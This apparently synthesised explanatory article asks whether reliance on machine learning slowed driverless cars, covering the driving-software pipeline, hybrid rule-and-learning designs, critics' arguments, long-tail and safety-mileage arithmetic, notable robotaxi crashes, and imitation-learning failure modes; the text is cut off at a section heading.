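# Has reliance on machine learning slowed self-driving cars? Learned, rule-based and hybrid driving systems

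## The parts of a self-driving system and which of them are learned

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Part of that software comes from machine learning, in which engineers adjust a program's internal numbers on many examples until its outputs are right. The rest consists of rules and formulas that engineers write themselves. Critics have argued since about 2016 that progress on driverless cars stalled because their makers relied too heavily on machine learning, and that adding explicit rules would make the cars reliable. Whether they are right depends partly on which parts of the software were learned, and when.

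### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually split driving into four steps: perception, prediction, planning and control. A pedestrian who steps into the road from behind a parked van requires all four within about a second. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a similar case in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school and crossed quickly in front of it, through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. A driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was approaching in the other lane at 17 mph.

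Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. While the child is hidden behind a Suburban, the list includes the Suburban but not her. Once her head and an arm are visible, the software has to recognise her as a person from those parts alone and then estimate how fast she is moving, usually from several sightings in a row.

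Prediction uses the list of objects, and usually a detailed map, to estimate where each object will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method extends an object's current motion in a straight line. This works fairly well for a child already running across a lane, but before the child appears there is no motion to extend.

*A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) divides planning into three layers: the route to the destination, the choice of manoeuvre (overtake, merge, give way), and the motion itself. The planner uses the predictions, the map and the route to produce a trajectory for the next few seconds, which is a path with a speed at each point. In Santa Monica, the planner had to change the trajectory almost at once from rolling past the queue to braking hard.

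Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects them as the car strays from the path.

At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres a second, and under hard braking of 8 metres per second squared it needs about 3.6 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second that the four steps take adds 0.76 metres to the stopping distance. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the Jaguar was moving at under 6 mph at contact, and that the company's own model estimates about 14 mph for a fully attentive human driver. The child reported minor injuries. In March 2026 the NTSB was still determining the probable cause.

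### Which steps were learned in 2015, and which are now

In August 2013 a Mercedes-Benz S-Class drove the 103 km from Mannheim to Pforzheim in ordinary traffic with a safety driver aboard. *Making Bertha Drive*, by Ziegler, Dang and colleagues, describes nearly every step of its software. The learned parts it describes are in perception. The team trained a classifier on a public collection of pedestrian images to find people up to 40 metres ahead, and a neural network classified traffic lights.

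The rest of the system used formulas. The tracker assumed that a pedestrian keeps a constant velocity. Prediction assumed that another vehicle would follow its lane and hold its distance from the right-hand edge. At junctions, a hand-written state diagram kept a stop line in force until the car was close enough for its sensors to cover the whole crossing. The planner searched for the trajectory with the lowest total penalty for straying from the middle of the lane, departing from the speed limit, accelerating, jerking and turning sharply, subject to hard limits that kept the car clear of other objects. The team left the production car's automatic emergency braking switched on, so the planner did not account for emergencies such as a child running out from behind a van.

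In 2015, deep neural networks, which have many layers and now dominate the field, were just becoming fast enough for use on the road. *Real-Time Pedestrian Detection With Deep Network Cascades* (Krizhevsky, Ogale and Ferguson, 2015) describes a pedestrian detector built at Google that chained such networks with faster, simpler image features and ran at 15 frames a second. At 17 mph, a car travels about half a metre between frames at that rate.

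Prediction was the next part to use machine learning. Waymo's *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* (2018) reports that by December 2018 the company used neural networks extensively for both perception and prediction, and it presents a learned planner as one research exploration. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) describes rule-based prediction methods as mostly being phased out.

The planner changed last. In November 2021, Niendorf and Agon (2021) announced in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that a learned planner had become the default on their company's autonomous vehicles in San Francisco and Palo Alto. The robotaxi developer Motional has since moved toward learned planning as well, complaining that hand-written rules conflict and interact in unforeseen ways. Neural networks now generate the trajectories in Waymo's taxis, and Tesla has replaced its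 older explicit code with a network. Control seems to have changed least, since many recent planners still output a trajectory that the car follows using a conventional feedback formula.

This order of events complicates the critics' case. When they began, the planner in a typical test car was probably hand-written, so an early stall can't easily be blamed on learned planning. The case is easier to make for perception and prediction. Around 2020, Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, told Ross in *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars* that prediction was by far the most problematic step, and that deep learning had difficulty anticipating human beings.

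### End-to-end training and single-network systems

Much of the disagreement depends on what "end-to-end" means. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the term overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It can describe how a system is trained or how it is built, and a car can be trained end-to-end without being built that way.

In the training sense, "end-to-end" describes where the error signal goes. A neural network learns when the training software measures how wrong its output was, works backwards to find how much each internal number contributed, and adjusts those numbers. If engineers train a pedestrian detector by itself, against boxes that people have drawn around pedestrians in photographs, it gets better at matching the boxes, but missing a child in front of the bumper may count the same as missing one on the far side of a park. In end-to-end training, the software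 measures the error in the driving decision and passes the signal back through the whole network to the sensor input. This adjusts the detector to reduce errors in the planner's decisions.

A single-network system is one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands or a trajectory, with no separate modules. Early examples converted a camera image directly into a steering angle.

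In a March 2025 interview, TWIML AI's *Waymo's Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Dragomir Anguelov* (2025), the head of Waymo's work on AI foundations distinguished training a system end-to-end from building it as a single component. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Anguelov said, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He favoured a few large components and added that the field had not agreed on whether there should be only one. Waymo's own network also has separate components. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), they exchange learned vectors, through which the error signal can pass, as well as explicit objects that engineers and other software can inspect. *PARA-Drive* (2024) calls such designs "end-to-end yet modular".

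Outside that literature, people use "end-to-end" more loosely. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against "pure end-to-end" systems, meaning single networks, and so does the company's vice president Srikanth Thirumalai in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It is also not always clear which companies use a single network. The British company Wayve says it trains one model for the entire driving task, yet Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram.

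The distinction between modular systems and single networks matters because critics make two complaints that people often treat as one. The first is that nobody can see why a learned system did what it did. With modules, an engineer can at least check whether a child was on the list of objects, whereas a pure single network need not produce a list. The second is that a system that learns from examples performs badly in situations the examples did not cover, and modules by themselves don't solve that problem.

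### Who is responsible for watching the road

The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale set by the engineering body SAE International. The argument is mostly about Levels 2 and 4. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system does all the driving without a human watching the road, but only in set places or conditions, and it must bring the car to a safe stop itself if something fails.

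People can still be involved in Level 4 driving. After the Santa Monica crash, according to the NTSB, a Waymo employee in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. This is remote assistance, in which staff outside the car supply information or advice.

If a Level 2 car fails to detect a child, the human driver may brake in time, and the mistake may never appear in a crash record. A Level 4 car has no human driver to catch its mistakes, so its crash rate measures the system alone, while a Level 2 car's crash rate measures the system and its supervisor together.

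### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Tests of planners have a similar split. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded situation, such as a drive in which a human braked for a pedestrian, and proposes a trajectory. The tester measures how far that trajectory is from the human's. A planner that proposes to continue at 17 mph gets an error of a few metres, but the car hits nobody because the next frame returns it to where the human had it.

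In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the car, in simulation or on a road. If the planner brakes late for a child, the car is closer to the child a moment later and has less room to recover.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners very differently. When the rule-based planner PDM-Closed came out, it had the best closed-loop results on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded drives. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes its open-loop performance as "very poor". Guan and colleagues conclude that distance from a recorded path gives only limited evidence of safe driving.

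Closed-loop simulations also differ among themselves, because the other road users may either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. The effect is large. In the results of Le Large and colleagues, a replay of the human driver's own recorded path scores 93.53 on nuPlan when the traffic replays too, and 80.32 when the traffic reacts, presumably because a recording can't adjust to cars that no longer behave as they did on the day. (Waymo's engineers call replayed traffic "open-loop simulation". In the more common usage such a test is still closed-loop, provided that the planner moves the car.)

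### Four ways to combine learning and rules

In a hybrid system, a learned part and hand-written rules both affect the path the car drives. There are four usual ways to build one.

1. Rules inside training: engineers turn rules into rewards or penalties that shape the network before it drives, as in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), where rules from the UK Highway Code form part of the reward.
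2. Rules that score or refine learned proposals: the network suggests one or more trajectories, and written criteria such as collision risk, progress and comfort select or adjust the one the car will follow.
3. A rule-based planner running beside a learned one: a switching mechanism picks between them, as in the design by Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, where the rule-based planner takes ordinary traffic and the learned planner takes the odd cases.
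4. A checker after the planner: a separate component accepts or rejects the proposed trajectory before the car follows it, with something simple, such as an emergency stop, in reserve.

The boundaries are not sharp. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) also puts rules inside training, but it uses the recorded decisions of rule-based planners as training examples instead of a reward. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) resembles a checker, but it works on the driving command and replaces a bad one with the closest command that its five safety rules allow. A checker can also contain learned parts. Waymo describes its own as AI-based, although it tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law.

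One car can also use several of these approaches at once. Mosaic, a system built by Le Large and colleagues, runs a rule-based planner alongside a learned planner whose output has already been refined by rules. It checks both trajectories for collisions and brakes hard if neither passes. The researchers observe that most learned planners already depend on some hand-written processing after the network. Combining rules with learning is therefore common practice, so the useful comparison is between particular combinations.

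## The argument that machine learning slowed driverless cars

Critics who blame machine learning for the slow arrival of driverless cars usually claim that progress stalled, that reliance on learning caused the stall, and that explicit rules or symbolic reasoning would fix it. (Symbolic reasoning means applying logical or algebraic steps to explicit representations of things, as an ordinary computer program does.) Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Progress might have stalled for lack of money, for example, and learning might have limits that hand-written rules share.

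### The missed deadlines

The evidence for a stall is mostly missed forecasts. Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks records that Urmson later expected them to join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years. In early 2019 Tesla's chief executive promised a million robotaxis by 2020, but Brooks (2023) still counted none in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*.

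Some critics denied that driverless cars existed at all. In August 2023 a California regulator let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operate around the clock across San Francisco. A week later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, objected that every self-driving car had either a safety driver aboard or a person watching remotely. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, took a similar view. "We're not even close," she said of the technology in the university's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023). In September 2026 she told Physics Today's *Q&A* that remote operators were "babysitting" all of today's cars. She cited a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, when Waymo's taxis stopped in the street to wait for their remote staff.

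This objection is partly about definitions, since Level 4 allows remote assistance. But the power cut suggests that a large fleet can depend heavily on its remote staff.

The claim that driverless cars have "stalled" is hard to defend now that Waymo's have driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Marcus also seems to have shifted towards forecasting slow growth. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025* expected truly driverless cars to stay in "a modest number of cities", mainly in good weather. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of his 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 came true. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his forecasts for 2029, including that driverless taxi rides will become common, though in fewer than half of the world's cities of 100,000 people or more. The remaining question is why driverless cars are several years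 behind what the companies promised.

### The case against learning

Marcus made this argument in a 2016 interview, which the 2023 post reprints at length. He argued that machine learning works when the world resembles the training data, so the cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto but had trouble with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. A person who comes across a parade sees a crowd and waits, while a car with little data on parades might wait too or might be confused by the mass of people.

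*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) illustrates the underlying weakness with a small experiment from 1998. A neural network was trained to copy binary numbers, so that an input of 1010 should produce 1010. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The network then copied new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically output 1110, with the final 0 that every training example had. A person would have worked out that the task was copying. In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus said that neural networks are good at interpolating between examples and much worse at extrapolating beyond them.

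The experiment used a simple network that learned about each digit separately. A network that applies the same internal numbers to every digit would probably pass, so the result depends a good deal on the network's design. Still, the driving examples look similar. Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) describes a Tesla using the company's "Full Self-Driving" software that recognised neither a person standing in the middle of a road nor the stop sign the person was holding up, and the human driver had to take over.

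In the same essay, Marcus wrote that the industry had "largely banked on scaling", meaning more data and larger networks. This was true of perception in 2022 but hardly of planning. According to Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019), some AI researchers also feared that deep learning had done indirect harm by drawing energy away from other research. That worry, too, applies more to AI in general than to cars, whose planners were still mostly hand-written in 2019.

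In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) locates the problem in perception. She distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what the sensors miss. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a human driver infers where the rest of it runs, but a vision system trained on clear markings may not recognize it. Cummings expects more training data to fill such gaps one at a time, at great expense.

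One of her examples counts against this argument, though. A truck driver backed up slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up too, and the two collided. Cummings writes that the shuttle "had no rule set to reference", and it couldn't drive in reverse. A rule-based shuttle would have failed in the same way if its programmer had forgotten that case. The first of her five lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* is that automation replaces human errors at the wheel with human errors in the code, which applies at least as much to hand-written code as to learned software.

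In 2026 she added that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", so that the same question can get different answers. That describes chatbots, which pick their words partly at random, but a planner's network doesn't have to do this. She raised a more relevant worry for cars in IEEE Spectrum, that a car may behave quite differently on the same stretch of road at another time of day, possibly because the sun is at a different angle.

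Stefan Seltz-Axmacher ran Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck start-up, and published an account of what had gone wrong when it closed in 2020. Mind Matters' *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough* quotes him as saying that the industry's biggest problem was that supervised machine learning (learning from labelled examples) "doesn't live up to the hype". He had expected exponential improvement but instead saw exponential increases in the cost of improving. In a further extract, reposted in the forum thread *Nvidia eclipses Intel as most valuable U.S. chipmaker*, he explained that as a model gets better, it becomes harder to find unfamiliar cases to train it on, and the data has to be more accurate. He thought this was why Comma.ai, with 5 to 15 engineers, performed about as well as Tesla's team of more than 100.

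### The proposed cure

Of these three critics, only Marcus recommends symbolic methods. His 2020 paper proposes systems that use both learned and symbolic parts to build, update and reason over an explicit internal model of the world. In the Nautilus essay, he justifies this by noting that a rule such as x = y + 2 works for any value of y, including numbers the program has not processed before. The copying network could not generalize in this way.

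Marcus's main evidence in the essay is a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. Each game has a new dungeon, so a program can't win by memorising the map. But NetHack draws its world in text characters, which makes perception almost trivial. Marcus concedes that symbolic systems have done poorly at recognising images, and a car has to recognise things before it can reason about them.

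Cummings also wants top-down reasoning in every safety-critical system, but she looks largely to people to supply it, and she recommends changes to human-AI collaboration, testing and certification. Seltz-Axmacher relied on people too, using remote drivers to take Starsky's trucks to and from the highway. Steven Shladover, who has worked on automated transport for more than 50 years, came closest to giving an engineering specification. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, he wrote that driving software cannot depend entirely on machine learning and needs "explicit algorithmic safety guardrails". He was asking for limits around a learned system, a much smaller change than the one Marcus has in mind.

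Marcus believes that events support his view. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he said that the big AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods while still claiming in public that scale was enough. He was talking about language models. The typical self-driving test car already combined learning with rules during the years when critics saw a stall, so anyone who proposes rules as the remedy has to say which rules the cars lacked.

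### How rare events outlast the training data

All of these critics point to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are individually very rare but together common. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat the usual process of test-driving cars and fixing the failures that appear. A small model with invented numbers shows how.

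Suppose that there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, and that a car meets each kind once per 10 million miles on average. Together they turn up once every 10,000 miles. If the encounters are random, the chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind after M miles of training drives is

e^(−M / 10 million).

After 10 million miles, the chance that a given kind is still unseen is e^(−1), or about 37%. About 368 kinds are still unseen, and the car meets one of them about every 27,000 miles (10 million divided by 368). After 50 million miles, the chance is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Only six or seven kinds are still unseen, and the car meets one of them about every 1.5 million miles, which is 55 times less often than after 10 million miles.

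A distribution with a heavier tail could have the same total of one rare event per 10,000 miles. Half of the events could still come from kinds that each occur once per 10 million miles, but there would now be 500 such kinds. The other half would come from 50,000 kinds that each occur once per billion miles.

| Training miles | Miles between unseen events: 1,000 equally rare kinds | Miles between unseen events: heavier tail |
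|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 27,000 | 15,000 |
| 50 million | 1.5 million | 21,000 |
| 100 million | 220 million | 22,000 |

With the heavier tail, 50 million miles are enough to deal with nearly all of the 500 more common kinds and about 5% of the others. After that, more driving barely helps until the fleet approaches a billion miles.

A real tail probably doesn't divide so neatly into common and rare kinds. Suppose instead that events that each occur once per 10 million miles cause, in total, about as many encounters as those that each occur once per 100 million miles, or once per billion. Each tenfold increase in driving then removes about the same number of surprises but costs ten times as much as the one before. A tail of this shape should produce roughly the exponentially rising costs that Seltz-Axmacher describes.

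The model is too favorable to machine learning because it assumes that a single sighting is enough to learn from. Cummings writes that a vision system needs tens of thousands of similar images to learn an object. Retraining can also fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training makes bad behavior harder to remove, because it is difficult to work out which new data would change it.

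In other respects the model is too pessimistic. A network can often handle a kind of event it has never encountered if it was trained on something similar, and a car that comes across a strange object may simply slow down or stop. Companies can also simulate rare events. Waymo's simulator can generate tornadoes and wandering elephants, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*, although Koopman told the same outlet that even the best simulators can't cover every random hazard.

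Remote staff handle some of the remaining problems. Koopman sees their presence as the industry's admission that it can't train cars to handle every rare situation, and he thinks that ability is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Remote help only works if the car detects that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations their training didn't cover.

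Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, so any mistake by a car without an equipment fault is an edge case "by definition". Edge cases would then explain every software error, so they can't serve as evidence that learning was the wrong method.

### Engineers who write rules face the same tail

The same arithmetic applies to hand-written rules. In the first version of the model, engineers who discover rare events by reviewing test drives have also missed 37% of the kinds after 10 million miles, and they can't write a rule for a situation they haven't thought of. Marcus's remark in 2023 that "there's no way to list all the crazy and out of ordinary things" is as much an argument against a rule book as against a training set.

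Combinations of ordinary things make the list longer. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and a car should stop, let the person cross and go on. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A rule to stop at stop signs and then proceed is right in the first situation and dangerous in the second. An engineer can add an exception for hand-held signs, but then needs more exceptions for a crossing guard who holds the sign loosely at one side, the folded sign on a school bus, and a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

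Engineers have two advantages over a training set. They can imagine events that have never happened, and they can write rules general enough to cover cases nobody imagined. "Don't drive into a solid object" applies to a fallen wardrobe as well as to a car, even if the system can't recognise a wardrobe. Marcus's parade example needs a similar general rule about crowds. But a general rule only works on what the perception system detects, and it can't easily capture some human judgements. Koopman, for example, once slowed down for a dog standing oddly on its hind legs in the road, then worked out that it was straining against a leash he couldn't see, with its owner at the roadside.

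### Waymo's opposite complaint

Waymo attributes problems with its early software to too much human design. That software relied on many specialised models, including separate ones to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. Waymo now calls this approach "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. It has moved to fewer, larger models and says data should determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". A prior here is an assumption that engineers build in, such as the Mercedes team's assumption in 2013 that other vehicles follow their lanes.

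Such a design could limit what a car can do. If the pedestrian detector passes the planner only a position, a size and a speed, even a good planner cannot respond to a police officer's gesture waving the car through a junction. Someone has to foresee the need, add a gesture output and then adjust everything that depends on it. A larger model can learn to use the gesture directly if its training data contains enough examples of police officers directing traffic.

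Waymo's complaint doesn't quite contradict the critics. Many of its specialised modules were themselves learned models, so the comparison is largely between many small networks and a few large ones. The company also still uses human design, keeping its checker and its detailed maps, which it describes as a powerful prior. It has a commercial interest in the argument too, since, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start. Still, Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, and it increased the share of learning in its software as it expanded. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that less learning would have been faster.

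### The burden of proving safety

Some of the delay might have nothing to do with how the software works. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars have the same death rate, the chance that they drive n hundred million miles without a death is e^(−1.09n). To claim with 95% confidence that its cars are safer, a company must drive them far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, 1.09n must reach 3, so n = 3 / 1.09 = 2.75, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

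By the same method, one death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below the human rate, takes about 8.8 billion miles. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires about 4 million miles without an injury.

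The real burden may be heavier. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the paper dated because every software update may invalidate the miles driven before it, and the human death rate varies widely with conditions and is easy for a company to cherry-pick. Hand-written software has the same problem, but learning may make it somewhat worse, since an engineer who edits one rule can sometimes show that the rest of the program behaves as before, while retraining a network may change its behaviour anywhere.

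No regulator made companies drive 275 million miles before they carried passengers, so the calculation can't account for the delay by itself. But it helps explain why an impressive demonstration is weak evidence of readiness. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalls in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* that Waymo gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought the technology was very close, and "then it still took a long time". He attributes this to a gap between demonstration and product that is especially wide where failures have serious consequences. By Shladover's figures, human drivers have a fatal crash only about once in 3.6 million hours, so a faultless half-hour is almost no evidence of safety.

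### The crashes that set companies back

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Cummings lists the death among the failures of systems that reason only from the bottom up. The NTSB's 2019 report describes a wider mix of failures. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else. With each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber had added a one-second pause before hard braking to avoid braking for false alarms.

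The wavering classification probably came from a learned component. The other faults were decisions by engineers. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months, and in December 2020 it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, Urmson's company.

The critics' argument fits some of Cruise's crashes better than others. In June 2022 one of its taxis began a left turn, wrongly predicted that an oncoming Prius would also turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the Prius hit it. According to Cummings in IEEE Spectrum, the Prius was going too fast to make that turn. If a learned model made the prediction, as was usual by then, the crash is a good example for advocates of hybrid systems, because a simple formula for cornering speed could have ruled the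 prediction out.

In March 2023 another Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that showed its true position. An assumption about bus length could come from training or from an engineer, so the crash doesn't clearly count against either method.

The crash that ended Cruise's service happened on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told the federal regulator in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Perception was therefore at fault, and it seems the planned response was too, since nobody had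 checked it against this situation.

Cruise's later troubles had more to do with management than with software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew the company's driverless permit after it failed to report the dragging fully and promptly. Shladover writes that an internal review then found serious problems with Cruise's safety culture, and that Cruise, unlike the other leading robotaxi companies, had no chief safety officer. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

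### Money and regulation

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022 without any such crash, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off and that it preferred to spend on driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. This is at most indirect evidence about machine learning, since a better method might have made driverless cars profitable sooner. Amazon gave up its driverless delivery project the same year, and Brooks attributes this to expense.

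Starsky's founder, Seltz-Axmacher, blamed machine learning only in part for the company's failure. He wrote that "timing, more than anything else" had sunk it. Investors had lost interest as the promised AI breakthroughs failed to appear, and trucking had been in recession for about 18 months. Starsky had also spent nearly all of its effort from September 2017 to June 2019 on safety engineering, which meant documenting how the truck could fail, testing it until it did and repairing the faults. This work led to a run on a public road with nobody in the truck, but according to Mind Matters, investors preferred new features to proven safety. Machine learning therefore contributed to Starsky's end indirectly, by disappointing people who had expected too much of it.

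Regulation explains less of the delay, at least in the United States. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that the rules placed no "meaningful limits" on companies' ability to develop driverless technology. The next month, California approved the round-the-clock service in San Francisco. The state stopped Cruise that autumn, but only after the crash, and Waymo kept operating in the city.

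## How learned planners are trained and where they fail

Apart from money and regulation, learning itself may run into a limit. Whether it does depends on how engineers train a planner, because the most common method, copying human drivers, has weaknesses that other methods partly avoid.

### Learning to drive by imitation

In imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, a network learns to do what a human driver did in the same situation. A company records people driving and splits the recordings into examples, each pairing a traffic situation with what the driver did over the next few seconds. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how planners improve with scale, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, or 5.6 million miles. In each example, the network receives five seconds of history and predicts the next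 eleven.

This network takes as input the perception system's list of objects, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but not camera images. It predicts the paths of eight road users at once, step by step, choosing each small movement from a fixed set much as a language model picks each next word from a vocabulary.

Training requires a measure of how wrong each output is, called the loss. Waymo's team uses cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the movement the driver actually made. The loss is 0.22 if p was 80% and 2.30 if p was 10%. Training lowers the average loss over 541 million examples.

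Other planners choose between whole trajectories. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) give their network a fixed list of candidates. Each candidate gets a target probability proportional to e^(−d²), where d is its distance from the human's path, so candidates close to that path also get some probability. Three candidates at distances 0, 1 and 2, for example, get 72%, 27% and 1%. The loss is the cross-entropy between these targets and the network's own probabilities.

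Neither loss specifically penalises collisions, so a trajectory half a metre from the human driver's gets about the same penalty whether that half metre is empty road or has a cyclist in it.

### Why small errors compound

A small steering error might move a car 20 centimetres towards the kerb. In an open-loop test the drift goes no further, but on the road the planner has to continue from a position slightly unlike those in its training data, so its next output is probably a little worse and the car drifts further. Human drivers rarely drift like this, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, call the underlying problem covariate shift, meaning that the situations in which a planner is used differ from those in its training data.

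Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated in 2010 how bad this can get. In their analysis, a drive has T steps, and the planner gets a penalty of up to 1 for each step that goes wrong. Its average chance of a mistake per step, in the situations that the human driver reached, is ε. For example, T could be 150, which is 15 seconds at ten decisions a second, and ε could be 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 steps.

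If something returned the car to the human's path after every mistake, the extra cost would be at most T × ε = 150 × 0.0001 = 0.015.

If nothing returns it, the extra cost can reach T² × ε = 22,500 × 0.0001 = 2.25.

The extra factor of T comes from failing to recover. Since ε is an average over the drive, in the worst case all of the risk (Tε, or 1.5%) falls on the first step. If the car makes an error there and never recovers, all 150 steps go wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is 1.5% of 150, or 2.25.

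Both figures are worst-case bounds, so neither predicts how often a car will crash. A planner that steers back to the middle of its lane after a small error could stay close to 0.015. Rowe and colleagues write that the weakness doesn't disappear merely because a company collects more data, and the formula partly supports them. Better imitation helps, because cutting ε to a tenth cuts both bounds to a tenth, but the 150-fold gap between the bounds remains until the planner learns to recover.

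Waymo trained its 2018 research planner to recover from drifting off course partly with artificial examples, in which engineers had moved the car off the human driver's path and drawn a path back.

### Causal confusion

A network can also match the recordings for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. Suppose that a driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the software records ten steps a second. A network that receives the car's recent motion could predict "brake" whenever the car was braking a tenth of a second earlier. This prediction is right on 598 of the minute's 600 steps and wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. If the network drove the car, it would never start braking, because it predicts "brake" only when the car is already braking.

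The most important step has little effect on the average loss. Engineers can hide the car's past motion in some training examples, as Waymo did in half of them for its 2018 planner, but this also removes useful information.

Real networks are less crude than this one, but there is evidence that they take similar shortcuts. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the car's own status largely explained planners' open-loop scores.

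*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts inside the networks. When the researchers randomly removed other vehicles from simulated scenes, the planners drove worse, although the emptier road should have been easier. The planners had apparently been relying on vehicles irrelevant to their path. The team also trained simple classifiers to read, from a network's internal values, where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, the information about the critical vehicle appeared too late. When the researchers replaced a wrong prediction with a correct one, the path they decoded from the network shifted towards a safer one.

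This last result suggests that late prediction caused at least some of the bad plans, which fits Gill Pratt's view that prediction was the hardest step. However, the main models were small and their training data contained no scenes with traffic lights, so the findings may not carry over to a commercial system.

### Practice in simulation

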